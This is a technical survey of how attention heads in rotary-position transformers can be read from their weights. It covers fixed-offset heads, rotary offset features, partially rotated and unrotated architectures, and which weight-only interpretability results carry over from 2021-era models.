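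A high sine share also doesn't reveal which offset a head prefers. If a block's queries all lie along one line and its keys along another, and its contribution peaks at offset p, its sine share is sin²(pθ_j). For the fastest block this is 0.71 at p = 1 but only 0.02 at p = 3, so a head that used this block to attend three tokens back would appear to barely use its sine part. The separate S_j and T_j contain the missing information, so computing the score curve over the offsets is better than relying on the sine share alone. Computing the curve requires choosing stream vectors, and Li averaged them over text.

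These measures can't identify induction heads. On ordinary text, induction heads mostly attend to the start of the sequence, and they attend to an earlier match only when a pattern repeats. Li's companion paper argues that fixed weights can't single them out because their distinguishing behaviour depends on the input. It also found that none of the summaries it tested of a single head's matrix, whether from the weights or from the attention pattern, could predict how much the model depends on that head. The weights may also contain a lot that the model hardly uses. Jamil and Kapadia found that the antisymmetric part of the weight matrix had two to seven times as many effective dimensions as the antisymmetric part of the scores on real text.

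Li acknowledges other limits of the study. It includes only one ALiBi model and one model with full rotation, and a fully rotary Qwen or Mistral model would be useful to add. Heads in the same layer resemble one another, so the effective sample size is between a seventh and a quarter of the number of heads. Llama's heads also share key weights in groups of four. The ablations change one head at a time, so they can miss heads that matter only in combination. They also hold the query and key biases fixed, since these aren't part of M_0. The constrained training used two-layer models, and Li names constrained pretraining at a larger scale as the direct way to disprove the main claim.

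## Heads that attend to a fixed offset whatever the tokens

Some heads produce nearly the same query and nearly the same key for every token, so a single curve of score over distance describes them well. In a head that matches content, the averages over text that Li used for such curves leave out most of the variation.

### A score that depends only on the offset

Suppose every token in a head has about the same pre-rotation query q and about the same pre-rotation key k. The score is then

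(W_Qx_m)ᵀR_τᵀ(W_Kx_n) ≈ qᵀR_τᵀk

The right side no longer contains the tokens. Each frequency block still contributes a wave, but the wave has the same height and the same starting angle for every pair of tokens:

score(τ) ≈ Σ_j A_j cos(θ_jτ + φ_j)

Here A_j is |q_j||k_j| and φ_j is the starting angle. The head still has a different matrix M_τ at every offset, but each matrix now gives only one number, the score at that offset.

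Such a head attends to offset Δ if its waves peak there together, which they do when φ_j = −Δθ_j in every block. For example, take blocks 0, 2, 4 and 8 of a 128-dimensional head with base 10,000, and turn each key pair one step ahead of its query pair, as in Barbero and colleagues' construction. With amplitudes of 1, the contributions are:

| Offset | θ = 1.00 | θ = 0.75 | θ = 0.56 | θ = 0.32 | Sum |
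|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 3.07 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 3.07 |
| 3 | −0.42 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.21 | −0.97 | −0.32 | −0.55 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 2.14 |

If each amplitude is 5, the previous token gets about 98 percent of the attention in a ten-token text. With the fastest block alone, at an amplitude of 20, the token at offset 7 would get 45 percent as much attention as the previous token, because the block makes almost a full turn between the two offsets. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes repeated diagonal stripes in attention maps to the period of a dominant block.

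### Slash-dominant heads in three models

*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* is named after the diagonal stripes that fixed-offset heads produce. It defines a head as slash-dominant at offset Δ if its attention weight at that offset, averaged over positions and prompts, is at least a threshold κ.

The team set κ to 0.1 and used the first 6,000 tokens of 500 prompts from LongBench v2, a long-text benchmark. They left out the first four tokens, which often attract unusually high attention. A head that spread its attention evenly over texts of this length would give any particular small offset an average weight of only about 0.0015. Still, a head can qualify while giving 90 percent of its attention to other offsets.

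The paper lists 39 such heads at offset 1 in Gemma-7B, 50 in Llama3-8B-Instruct and 86 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At offset 4, it lists 1, 1 and 3, respectively. Some heads appear at more than one offset. For example, head 1 in Gemma's first layer qualifies at every offset from 1 to 4, so it attends to several recent tokens.

To check whether the stripes depend on meaningful text, the team ran the same heads on 500 prompts of tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. The table gives the average attention weight at the listed offset for six heads (layers and heads count from 0):

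| Model | Head | Offset | Real text | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Layer 0, head 7 | 1 | 0.904 | 0.999 |
| Gemma | Layer 19, head 13 | 1 | 0.364 | 0.741 |
| Llama 3 | Layer 14, head 26 | 1 | 0.516 | 0.701 |
| Qwen2.5 | Layer 21, head 15 | 1 | 0.699 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5 | Layer 0, head 6 | 1 | 0.655 | 0.572 |
| Qwen2.5 | Layer 6, head 15 | 4 | 0.114 | 0.049 |

Most heads kept at least half of their score on random tokens, and many scored higher on them than on real text. The preference for an offset therefore doesn't need meaningful input. But the score doesn't depend on the offset alone, or the two columns would be equal. Gemma's head in layer 19 gives the previous token twice as much attention on random tokens as on real text, so something in the content of real text must draw attention away. The cosine sum only partly describes heads like this one.

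The paper also finds much fainter stripes at offsets between 500 and 5,000 in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. One Qwen2.5 head gives an average of 0.7 percent of its attention to offset 2,294, and 2.3 percent when the tokens are random. Often one head has several such stripes, as expected from a sum of waves, which has smaller peaks far from its main one.

### How constant the queries and keys are

To measure how much the queries and keys vary, the team stacked a text's pre-rotation queries and keys into separate matrices and computed the singular values of each. If the square of the largest singular value makes up nearly all of the sum of squares, the matrix is nearly rank one, meaning that its rows are almost multiples of a single vector. In each of the three models, this share averaged above 0.9 for either the queries or the keys of slash-dominant heads, and it was lower in other heads. The lengths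 of the vectors also varied little, by at most 12 percent on average.

However, the cosine sum applies only if both the queries and the keys are constant. If only the queries are, each key has its own curve, and a key with the right content can get the highest score at a distance other than the head's usual offset. In Llama's head 26 of layer 14, the share is 0.965 for the queries but 0.788 for the keys, so the varying part of a key is typically about half as long as the constant part. Yang and colleagues require both queries and keys to stay similar from token to token, and in one Qwen2.5 head with a strong diagonal they measured similarities of 0.99 for the queries and 0.96 for the keys.

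The measure also gives most weight to the largest dimensions. Many heads have a few slow blocks with very long query and key pairs. If these pairs hardly varied, the whole query would look nearly constant even when the fast blocks, which produce a narrow stripe, varied with the content. The lower values in other heads make this less of a concern, but measuring each block separately would show whether it happens.

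Yang and colleagues argue that diagonals needn't come only from fast blocks, while *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* finds that fast blocks matter most. These claims are compatible because, with constant queries and keys, blocks of any speed give the same score everywhere along a diagonal, but only fast blocks can give neighboring diagonals clearly different scores.

The evidence for fast blocks comes from a test that left about a tenth of the blocks unrotated, chosen from the fastest, middle or slowest third. In head 26 of Llama's layer 14, attention to the previous token fell from 0.516 to 0.077 when the unrotated blocks were fast, but stayed above 0.5 when they came from the middle or slowest third. A few results look odd. For Gemma's head in layer 19, all three versions gave exactly 0.282, which suggests a measurement problem rather than three equal effects.

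### Full-rank weights and nearly constant queries

Nearly constant queries might seem to imply a W_Q of very low rank, but this is not what the team found. The next table gives the number of dimensions needed to account for 95 percent of the squared size of each matrix:

| Model | Head | Queries | Keys | W_Q | W_K | Head size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Layer 0, head 7 | 2 | 2 | 122 | 135 | 256 |
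| Gemma | Layer 19, head 13 | 20 | 18 | 221 | 203 | 256 |
| Llama 3 | Layer 14, head 26 | 1 | 23 | 80 | 98 | 128 |
| Qwen2.5 | Layer 21, head 15 | 1 | 33 | 109 | 105 | 128 |
| Qwen2.5 | Layer 0, head 6 | 3 | 1 | 90 | 107 | 128 |

In most of these heads, the singular values of W_Q and W_K would not show that the queries or keys are nearly constant. Gemma's head 4 in layer 0 is one exception, since ten dimensions are enough for each weight matrix.

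A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let W_Q be the identity, which has full rank and treats both directions equally, and let the stream vectors be (10, 1) and (10, −1). The queries equal the stream vectors, so about 99 percent of their squared length lies along the first axis. They are nearly constant because the inputs share a large component.

In layer 0 of Gemma and Llama 3, the common component of the queries and keys comes from the token embeddings, which are the layer's inputs. These embeddings lie roughly on a cone, which means that they all make about the same angle with some axis. W_Q and W_K pass their shared component on to the queries and keys.

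To test this, the team measured each token's component along the singular direction of W_Q that contributes most to the queries. In Gemma's slash-dominant heads, the standard deviation over the vocabulary was only 4 to 8 percent of the mean. In Llama 3 it was 8 to 34 percent, so the cone description fits less closely there. Along a random direction, the standard deviation was about ten times the mean or more.

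In Gemma's head 1 of layer 0, the largest singular value of W_Q accounts for 5 percent of the matrix's squared size, but 92 percent of the squared size of the queries lies along one direction.

Qwen2.5 gets its constant vectors from biases. In the seven layer-0 heads that the paper examines, the key biases have lengths between 109 and 467, while the product of W_K and an embedding x has an average length of 7 to 10. (One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but its figures and conclusion are both consistent with the biases being larger.) Most of the query biases are only 1.3 to 3 times as long as W_Qx is on average, but one is 13 times as long.

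With biases, the score is

(W_Qx_m + b_Q)ᵀR_τᵀ(W_Kx_n + b_K)

Expanding this product gives the term b_QᵀR_τᵀb_K, which depends only on the offset and can be computed from the parameters. M_τ omits this term, so even computing M_τ for every offset would not reveal the main reason such a head attends more at a certain distance.

The bias term isn't the whole score, so a head's attention can still depend on what the tokens are even when its keys are almost constant by the paper's measure. In Qwen2.5's head 6 of layer 0, 99.9 percent of the squared length of the keys lies along one direction. But softmax depends on absolute differences between scores, not relative ones. A typical query in this head has a length of about 15, and the part of a key that depends on the token has a length of about 7, so that part could change a score by up to 9 after division by √128, although real vectors will rarely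 line up so well.

A compression test also suggests that much of W_Q and W_K is unused in some heads. The team ranked the singular directions of each matrix by how strongly they were used on real text. Where few directions were enough, they discarded the rest. In Qwen2.5, this removed 6.5 percent of the query and key parameters and did not change the average score of 37.8 on LongBench, an earlier version of the benchmark. In Llama 3, removing 5.9 percent lowered the score from 38.6 to 38.0.

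The explanation of where the constant vectors come from covers only layer 0. In later layers, the inputs depend on everything earlier layers have written. The paper proves that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, gradient descent produces a previous-token head if the embeddings share a component and the waves of the fast blocks add up to a sharp peak. But the proof trains only the query weights and assigns token content to slow blocks in advance, so it does not yet explain Gemma's middle layers.

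### The angle between paired weight vectors

An earlier measure uses only W_Q and W_K. Chen and Yan, in *What Rotary Position Embedding Can Tell Us* (2024), computed the cosine of the angle between the two rows of W_Q that produce a frequency block, and did the same for the two corresponding rows of W_K.

If the two rows of W_Q are parallel, say a and ca for some number c, then the query pair is (a·x, c(a·x)). It lies on the same line for every token. If the rows of W_K are also parallel, say b and gb, the block's cosine and sine parts are multiples of a single matrix:

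S_j = (1 + cg) abᵀ

T_j = (c − g) abᵀ

The block then contributes the fixed matrix abᵀ times a wave in τ. Only the number multiplying the matrix changes with the offset, not the matrix itself.

The wave's height in such blocks depends on a·x_m and b·x_n, and if one of these products changes sign, the peak becomes a trough. Chen and Yan's conclusion that these blocks favour certain relative positions and respond less to the input is therefore only partly right. A block produces the same curve for all tokens only if a·x_m and b·x_n are also nearly constant. The weights alone can't guarantee this; the embeddings must lie on a cone or meet a similar condition.

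Another problem with the angle as an indicator is that rotating a block's query and key pairs by the same amount can change the angle between the rows without changing the head's scores. Suppose the two rows of W_{Q,j} are perpendicular and have lengths 10 and 1, so their cosine is 0. After a 45-degree rotation, the rows have equal lengths and a cosine of 0.98. The ratio of the two singular values of W_{Q,j} would be a better measure because it stays at 10 to 1.

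The average absolute cosine was high in roughly the first three layers of the eight models that Chen and Yan studied, then low until a slight rise in the last layer. In the first layer of the chat version of Llama-2-7B, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.54 across heads. Random rows of that size would average about 0.012, so training must have produced these values. In the same layer of the base model, the cosines of query pairs and their matching key pairs had a correlation of 0.86, as one would expect if the model uses both to fix a block's direction.

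Chen and Yan interpret parallel rows as a sign of basic syntax and perpendicular rows as a sign of meaning. Their evidence is thin. For each model, they used two short questions to compare the first-layer heads with the highest and lowest average cosine. The high-cosine heads attended mostly to prepositions, articles and special tokens, while the low-cosine heads attended to every token of a phrase. But the theory predicted a preference for certain distances, not for certain tokens such as prepositions.

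It is also unclear which rows they compared. They define a pair as two adjacent rows, but the Transformers library, whose format they used for several Llama models, usually pairs rows half a head apart. They don't mention converting between the two, and without a conversion their angles would be between rows from different blocks.

They put the measure to use in fine-tuning. When they compared base models with fine-tuned versions, the rows that had changed most were nearly perpendicular. They therefore froze every query pair whose cosine exceeded a cutoff and trained the rest on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, using LoRA, a method that trains small low-rank updates. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

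| Frozen query pairs | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 10.9 | 58.8 |
| 77% (cutoff 0.01) | 34.3 | 11.3 | 58.8 |
| 92% (cutoff 0.001) | 35.0 | 10.7 | 58.9 |

Fine-tuning evidently works without training most of the query rows. It is less clear whether the angle picks out the right rows to train. A cutoff of 0.001 would freeze about 95 percent of random pairs, so the pairs left to train are close to an arbitrary selection. Freezing the same number of pairs at random would have been a useful comparison.

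### Rotary offset features

The worked example had an unwanted second peak at offset 45. A real head has to suppress such peaks over thousands of tokens, and Jonasson describes slow blocks that do this.

In one head of Phi-1, a small model with 16 frequency blocks per head, the waves of the average query and key add up to a curve that is high at offsets 0 and 1 and then drops quickly. Block 12 has the longest average query and key pairs, and it contributes about −35 at offset 0.

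At distances up to about 50 tokens, block 12 lowers every score by almost the same amount, which has almost no effect on the softmax. Further away, it lowers the scores more, including at distances where the other waves rise again. Without this block, the head would attend to some distant tokens.

Jonasson calls a block a rotary offset feature if its contribution is lower at every later distance, up to the model's context length N, than at offset zero. Two bounds follow from this definition. Let α be the angle from the average query pair forward to the average key pair, between 0 and 2π, so that the block contributes

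A cos(τθ − α)

This has to fall at first, which requires α to be more than π. It then reaches its lowest point, rises again and returns to its starting value when τθ = 2α − 2π. For that to happen only after the end of the context, α has to satisfy

α > π + Nθ/2

Since α can't exceed 2π, the block must also turn less than once over the whole context:

θ < 2π/N

(Jonasson's formula for the wave has a plus sign in place of the minus, but the bounds hold for the minus.)

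Phi-1 has a context of 2,048 tokens, over which block 12 turns about 117 degrees. The angle α must therefore be at least 239 degrees. At 250 degrees, for example, the block would contribute −0.34A at offset zero, −A at an offset of about 1,200 and −0.68A at the end of the context. Block 10 makes slightly more than one full turn over the same context, so it can't be an offset feature. Consistent with this, the average key pairs are much longer from block 11 onwards than in block 10.

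Jonasson then tested the bounds on Phi-1, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which rotate 32 of 64, all 128 and 64 of 192 head dimensions. The test counts a block of a head as an outlier if its average key pair is longer than 6:

| | Phi-1 | Llama-2-7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context length | 2,048 | 4,096 | 163,840 |
| Blocks slow enough for the frequency bound | 31% | 28% | 28% |
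| Outliers that meet the frequency bound | 97% | 95% | 92% |
| Outliers that meet the angle bound | 88% | 72% | 66% |
| Same, with 6 degrees of tolerance | 94% | 84% | 84% |

The frequency bound generalises well across quite different designs and requires only the context length and the rotation rates. It also fits the bands of long query and key pairs that Oka and colleagues found in other models. The angle bound is less exact, but a random angle would satisfy it only about a third of the time. Both bounds indicate where outliers can occur but not which heads have them, and most slow blocks in these models aren't outliers.

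Phi-1 also has fast blocks that work like those in the example. In the heads where block 0 has the longest average keys, the angle α is about one radian. Block 0 turns one radian per token, so its wave peaks at the previous token.

There are important exceptions to the average key, however. In the Phi-1 head with the strong block 12, two of more than 800 tokens, the end-of-text marker and the first newline, have keys that point the same way as the queries in that block. The block raises the attention scores of these two tokens and lowers those of all the others, and the head gives the two a large share of its attention. The head's distance curve therefore applies to every token except these two.

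### What each method needs besides W_Q and W_K

| Method | Additional information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Row angles (Chen and Yan) | The correct pairing of rows | Whether a block's direction is fixed, up to a half turn |
| Frequency bound (Jonasson) | Rotation rates and context length | Which blocks could be offset features |
| Average curves and angle bound (Jonasson) | Average queries and keys from text | The preferred distances of a typical token |
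| Constant queries and keys in layer 0 (*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*) | Token embeddings and biases | Whether one curve fits the whole vocabulary |
| The same in later layers | Queries and keys from text | Whether one curve fits the tokens in that text |

Embeddings and biases are parameters too, so a researcher can find the fixed-offset heads of layer 0 without running the model. The researcher computes the query and key of every token in the vocabulary, checks how much they vary, and draws the curve from their averages.

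Drawing the curves for later layers requires text, but very little of it. W_Q and W_K are linear, so a head's average query is W_Q times the average normalised stream vector, plus any bias, and its average key is computed the same way with W_K. One average vector per layer is therefore enough to draw the curves of all its heads. Checking whether a curve describes a head well takes more data, because a head that matches content also has an average query and key, and its curve looks no different.

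## Models that leave part of each head unrotated

Only the rotated dimensions make a head's query-key matrix change with the offset. Some designs leave part of each head unrotated, and others omit the rotation in whole layers. Engineers do this mainly to save memory or to handle longer texts, but both designs also give the head a fixed matrix for at least part of its score.

### The constant part and the rotating part

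Suppose a model rotates r of a head's d dimensions. Let W_{Q,u} and W_{K,u} be the rows of W_Q and W_K that produce the other d − r. Then

M_τ = C + Σ_j [cos(τθ_j) S_j − sin(τθ_j) T_j], where C = W_{Q,u}ᵀW_{K,u}

and the sum runs over r/2 frequency blocks. C is the same at every offset, so its singular values and composition scores are well defined. M_0 is a less natural choice here, because it adds the cosine parts to C at a strength they have only at offset zero. The split doesn't depend on how one writes the weights, since no change of basis that preserves the head's scores can move weights between C and the blocks.

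In one of Pythia's 64-dimensional heads, the 48 unrotated dimensions make up C and the other 16 form eight blocks, so 17 fixed matrices describe the head at every offset. The eight blocks cover the usual range of rates, θ_j = 10,000^(−2j/16):

| Part of the head | Tokens per turn | Cosine at offset 1 | Cosine at offset 10 | Cosine at offset 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 0 | 6.3 | 0.54 | −0.84 | 0.56 |
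| Block 2 | 63 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Block 4 | 628 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.84 |
| Block 6 | 6,283 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Block 7 | 19,869 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Unrotated dimensions | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Block 7 turns only 37 degrees over Pythia's context of 2,048 tokens, so for most purposes it behaves like more unrotated dimensions.

Gemma 4 seems to separate the two parts more sharply. According to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), the model's full-attention layers use a base of one million and rotate only the first quarter of the dimension pairs. If those pairs keep the rates they would have in a fully rotated head, even the slowest completes a turn in about 200 tokens, so the head has no slow blocks.

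### Separate channels in latent attention

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores one short vector c_n for each token, and each head computes its key as W_Uc_n. Without rotation, the score is x_mᵀW_QᵀW_Uc_n, so software can multiply W_Qᵀ and W_U in advance and compare queries with the stored vectors directly. A rotation between the two matrices would make the product different at every offset, which is an obstacle both to this shortcut and to reading the weights.

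DeepSeek's solution gives each head an unrotated channel, which uses the stored vector, and a smaller rotated channel. *Tucker Attention* (2026) calls the unrotated channel "purely semantic" and writes the score as the sum of the two channels' dot products, which is the split above with C as the unrotated term. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model from a Korean government project that also builds on latent attention.

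DeepSeek-V4 has a different design, which makes its weights harder to read. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model rotates only the last 64 dimensions of each query and key. For distant text, however, each key is a weighted blend of several tokens, with weights that depend on the tokens. The constant matrix C therefore shows how a query matches a summary of a passage, not a single token. Some layers also use a separate scoring network to select which summaries a query can attend to, so a summary that matches well under C may receive no attention.

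### Layers with no rotation

Kimi K3 uses no rotation. According to SGLang, a project that develops software for running language models, 24 of its 93 layers use latent attention. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it with each token. The model gets information about position from this memory, because its contents depend on the order of the updates. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, believes K3 is the first frontier-level model with no position encoding anywhere. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps the KDA layers and replaces the other 24 with sparse attention, in which a query attends only to selected tokens.

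In Kimi K3's latent-attention heads, the same matrix, W_QᵀW_K, applies at every distance, as it did for the token-token term in the 2021 models. Only about a quarter of the layers have these heads.

Leading open-weight models of 2026 thus differ widely in how much they rotate:

| Model | Rotation |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | None |
| GLM-5 | 64 of 256 query-key dimensions |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Last 64 dimensions of queries and keys |
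| Gemma 4 | A quarter of the pairs in full-attention layers, all pairs in sliding-window layers |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Part of each head in 16 attention layers; the other 48 layers use linear attention |

### How small the rotated share can be

In *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential* (2026), Khan, Gummadi and colleagues trained models with one billion and eight billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, varying the share of each head that they rotated. Models with at least 10 percent rotation ended with similar training losses, while those with no rotation or a single rotated pair clustered at a higher loss.

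Perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, shows the size of the gap. The columns give the model size and the training length:

| Rotated share | 1B, 2,048 tokens | 1B, 8,192 tokens | 8B, 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.90 | 79.69 | 6.80 |
| 4% (one pair) | 14.55 | 18.83 | – |
| 10% | 12.86 | 14.39 | 6.42 |
| 25% | 13.07 | 14.64 | 6.37 |
| 50% | 12.96 | 14.15 | 6.18 |
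| 75% | 13.09 | 13.76 | 6.07 |
| 100% | 12.78 | 13.55 | 6.11 |

The perplexity of 79.69 comes from a training run that became unstable. Normalising the lengths of the queries and keys (QK-norm) stabilised training and lowered the perplexity to 19.09.

A single rotated pair probably helps so little because its wave nearly repeats every six tokens. With 10 percent of its dimensions rotated, a head of the smaller model has three pairs that rotate at different rates.

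Khan and colleagues conclude that rotating about 10 percent of each head is enough to match full rotation. The evidence for this is good for the small model on short texts. With longer texts or the larger model, 10 percent rotation is 5 to 6 percent worse than full rotation. Each of these differences is within two standard errors, but perplexity tends to fall as the rotated share rises in both columns. Khan and colleagues also saw the 10 percent run begin to separate from the others at longer lengths.

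A small rotated share is attractive for weight-only analysis. In the eight-billion-parameter model with about 10 percent of each head rotated, C covers 116 of a head's 128 dimensions, and only six blocks vary with the offset. However, the losses don't measure how much the heads use the rotated and unrotated parts.

### Removing the rotation after training

Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, train a model with rotation and then take it out of every layer. Their method, DroPE, follows the removal with a recalibration step, which is further training at the original context length. They tested it on a model with 494 million parameters, keeping the total at 16 billion tokens and changing only when they removed the rotation:

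| Rotation removed | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23.77 |
| Halfway through | 22.42 |
| With 2 billion tokens left | 21.73 |
| Never | 21.72 |

So the model can work without rotation, but it learns faster with it. Gelberg and colleagues explain this with an extreme case in which every token in a text is the same. A model without position encoding then gives all earlier positions equal attention, and its query and key weights receive no training signal. Token embeddings are nearly the same at the start of training, so a model without position encoding is slow to develop a preference for certain positions. A rotary head can give more attention to the previous token from the start.

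The method also works on models that are already trained. A SmolLM model with 360 million parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens, recovered more than 95 percent of its benchmark performance within 5 billion tokens of recalibration. On texts twice as long as those in its training, the fully recalibrated model found a hidden number 75 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for YaRN, a method that keeps the rotation but slows some of the blocks. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) applied DroPE to a model with 120 billion parameters. Removing the rotation raised the loss by about 0.12 nats, but the loss recovered quickly.

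After DroPE, each head's query-key matrix is the same at every offset. This matrix differs from the original head's M_0 because recalibration also trains W_Q and W_K. Comparing the singular vectors of the two matrices would show how much of M_0 remains.

The longer recalibration runs also used QK-norm, because at the highest learning rate the final loss was 6.33 without it and 2.50 with it. The normalisation divides the score by the lengths of the query and the key. Dividing by the query's length scales all of its scores equally, but dividing by the keys' lengths can change which key scores highest, so W_QᵀW_K alone no longer determines how the keys rank.

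### Does the constant matrix hold the content?

The term x_mᵀCx_n depends only on the two stream vectors. In this narrow sense, C matches content and the rotating part handles position, as *Tucker Attention* implies with its label for the unrotated channel. *Chimera* (2026), a paper on image generation, similarly describes attention without position encoding as "a content-matching operation". But the stream vectors can contain information about position, so x_mᵀCx_n can depend on position too.

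DroPE models are a clear counterexample to a strict division of labour. All their query-key matrices are constant, yet they predict text about as well as rotary models. Any use they make of position in choosing where to attend must go through those matrices.

*How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* shows one way an unrotated head can favour recent tokens. Suppose an earlier layer averages over the last 64 tokens. Its outputs at neighbouring positions share 63 of their 64 terms, outputs two positions apart share 62, and outputs 64 apart share none. Nearby stream vectors therefore become more similar, and a later head can turn this similarity into a higher score for recent tokens. Averaging over all the text so far gives a much weaker signal, because the average at position 1,000 shares 99 percent of its terms with the average ten positions earlier.

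The paper tested this on models with up to 350 million parameters that alternate sliding-window layers with unrotated full-attention layers. It measured a head's average score at each offset:

ℓ(τ) = E[x_mᵀCx_{m−τ}]

A head in these layers has no rotating part, so C is its whole query-key matrix. At the start of training the average hardly varied with distance, but it soon favoured recent tokens. The effect also appeared with random tokens, so it is not due only to neighbouring words in real text often sharing a topic, which could produce a similar curve. The paper extends the result to models with KDA layers, so Kimi K3's constant matrices may well carry positional information too.

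The rotating part can also match content, so the other half of the inference fails too. In Pythia, a match stored in block 7 keeps at least 80 percent of its cosine part throughout the context.

Even in a head that did divide the work neatly, neither part would explain the attention. The parts add before the softmax, so their exponentials multiply. Suppose a query can attend to 100 tokens, C adds 4 to the score of the one token with the right content, and the rotating part adds 4 to the score of the previous token:

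| Scores used | Previous token has the right content | A different token has the right content |
|---|---|---|
| C only | 36% on the previous token | 36% on the matching token |
| Rotating part only | 36% on the previous token | 36% on the previous token |
| Both | 97% on the previous token | 26% on each of the two |

The head attends decisively only when the two conditions coincide, which neither part shows alone.

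For a given head, a researcher could test the division of labour directly:

1. Run the model on text and compute the constant score x_mᵀCx_n and the rotating score x_mᵀ(M_τ − C)x_n separately for every query and key. Subtract each query's average from both.
2. Average each score at every offset. This gives two curves over distance, and what remains after subtracting a curve depends on the particular tokens.
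3. Compare the sizes. If C handles only content, its curve should be nearly flat. If the rotating part handles only position, its remainder should be small.
4. Recompute the softmax using only the remainder of the constant score and the curve of the rotating score. If the attention pattern hardly changes, the division holds for that head.

Repeating the test on random tokens would show whether a slope in the constant score's curve comes from position or from neighbouring words having related meanings.

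## Which results read from weights alone carry over to rotary models

In most rotary models, the rotation acts only between W_Q and W_K. Weight-only tools that don't multiply these two matrices therefore work as they did in 2021, whatever the offset between tokens. Tools that do multiply them require a specified offset, and some of their results can reverse when the offset changes.

### The OV circuit

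W_OV is the same at every offset, so the OV table, the copying test and composition through values all carry over unchanged. If a later head h₂ moves information that an earlier head h₁ wrote, their combined effect is W_OV(h₂)W_OV(h₁).

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) used OV tables to test every head in six models for 20 relations, such as country to capital. Five of the models use rotary embeddings: Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Phi-2. The sixth is GPT-2 XL. Each relation has a list of token pairs, such as "France" and "Paris", and a head's score is the share of pairs in which the second token is among the outputs that the first token raises most. For most relations this means the top 10, or the top 25 in Llama.

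They then ran the models on short prompts to see what the heads output. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the two scores was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for country to capital, but only 0.36 for a word's last letter. That correlation rose to 0.67 when each head could attend only to the word itself, so part of the mismatch comes from where the heads attend.

Removing the heads that scored highest for a relation also damaged the matching task much more than removing random heads. These are the accuracies for Pythia 12B, where they removed up to 150 of the 1,440 heads:

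| Relation | Intact model | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, intact | Other tasks, relation's heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Name copying | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

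The damage was mostly specific to the relation, though the comparative heads were a partial exception. The drops were often smaller in the Llama models, but for 9 of 11 relations they were still larger than the drops in both comparisons.

Elhelo and Geva also asked GPT-4o to describe the most prominent entries in each head's table, without giving it a list of relations. It found a pattern in 62 percent of the heads of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. In a human check, it was right 80 percent of the time about whether there was a pattern. It found patterns in a smaller share of heads in the early layers, whose outputs may not correspond to words.

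An OV table shows how a head uses a token it attends to, but not when the head attends to that token. Elhelo and Geva list the omission of W_QK from their analysis as a limitation. Successor heads show why both the QK and OV weights matter. A successor head attends to an item such as "Monday", and its OV circuit raises the logit of the next item in the sequence. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found these heads in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and larger models.

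*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) searched for successor heads by looking only for heads that attend to the current token. The top candidates in OLMo 1B and OLMoE gave the current token 98 and 95 percent of their attention. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate gave the current token only 7 percent and the previous token 91 percent. The paper infers that Pythia's successor mechanism is different, but the search may have found an ordinary previous-token head. The head's OV table would help settle this, and it can be computed despite the rotation.

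### When the values rotate too

*RoVE* rotates each value by its token's position and turns the head's output back by the query's position. The head then has a different OV matrix at every offset:

W_OV,τ = W_OR_τᵀW_V

A two-dimensional head with W_O = W_V = I that rotates values by a quarter turn per token copies a token's vector perfectly at offset 0. At offset 2 it writes the negative of that vector, so it would lower the logits that it raises at offset 0. A copying test on W_OW_V would describe only the behavior at offset 0. Composition through values would also need an offset for each of the two heads, because each head's attention covers its own distance.

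This may become a practical problem, because rotating the values seems to help. *RoVE* trained GPT-2-style models with 354 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens. Rotating the values lowered perplexity only from 15.64 to 15.52 within that length, but from 48.61 to 18.40 at 4,096 tokens, with YaRN applied to both models. These are small models, but DeepSeek-V4 already uses the same operation on the last 64 dimensions of its stored vectors. Its OV matrices therefore have a constant part and a rotating part, like the query-key matrices of a partly rotated head.

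### Token tables and composition through keys

In a rotary model, the 2021 query-key token table becomes a separate table, W_EᵀM_τW_E, for each offset τ. Like the original, these tables describe only heads in the first layer, whose inputs are the token embeddings. Heads in later layers also read the outputs of earlier heads, and composition scores measure how strongly.

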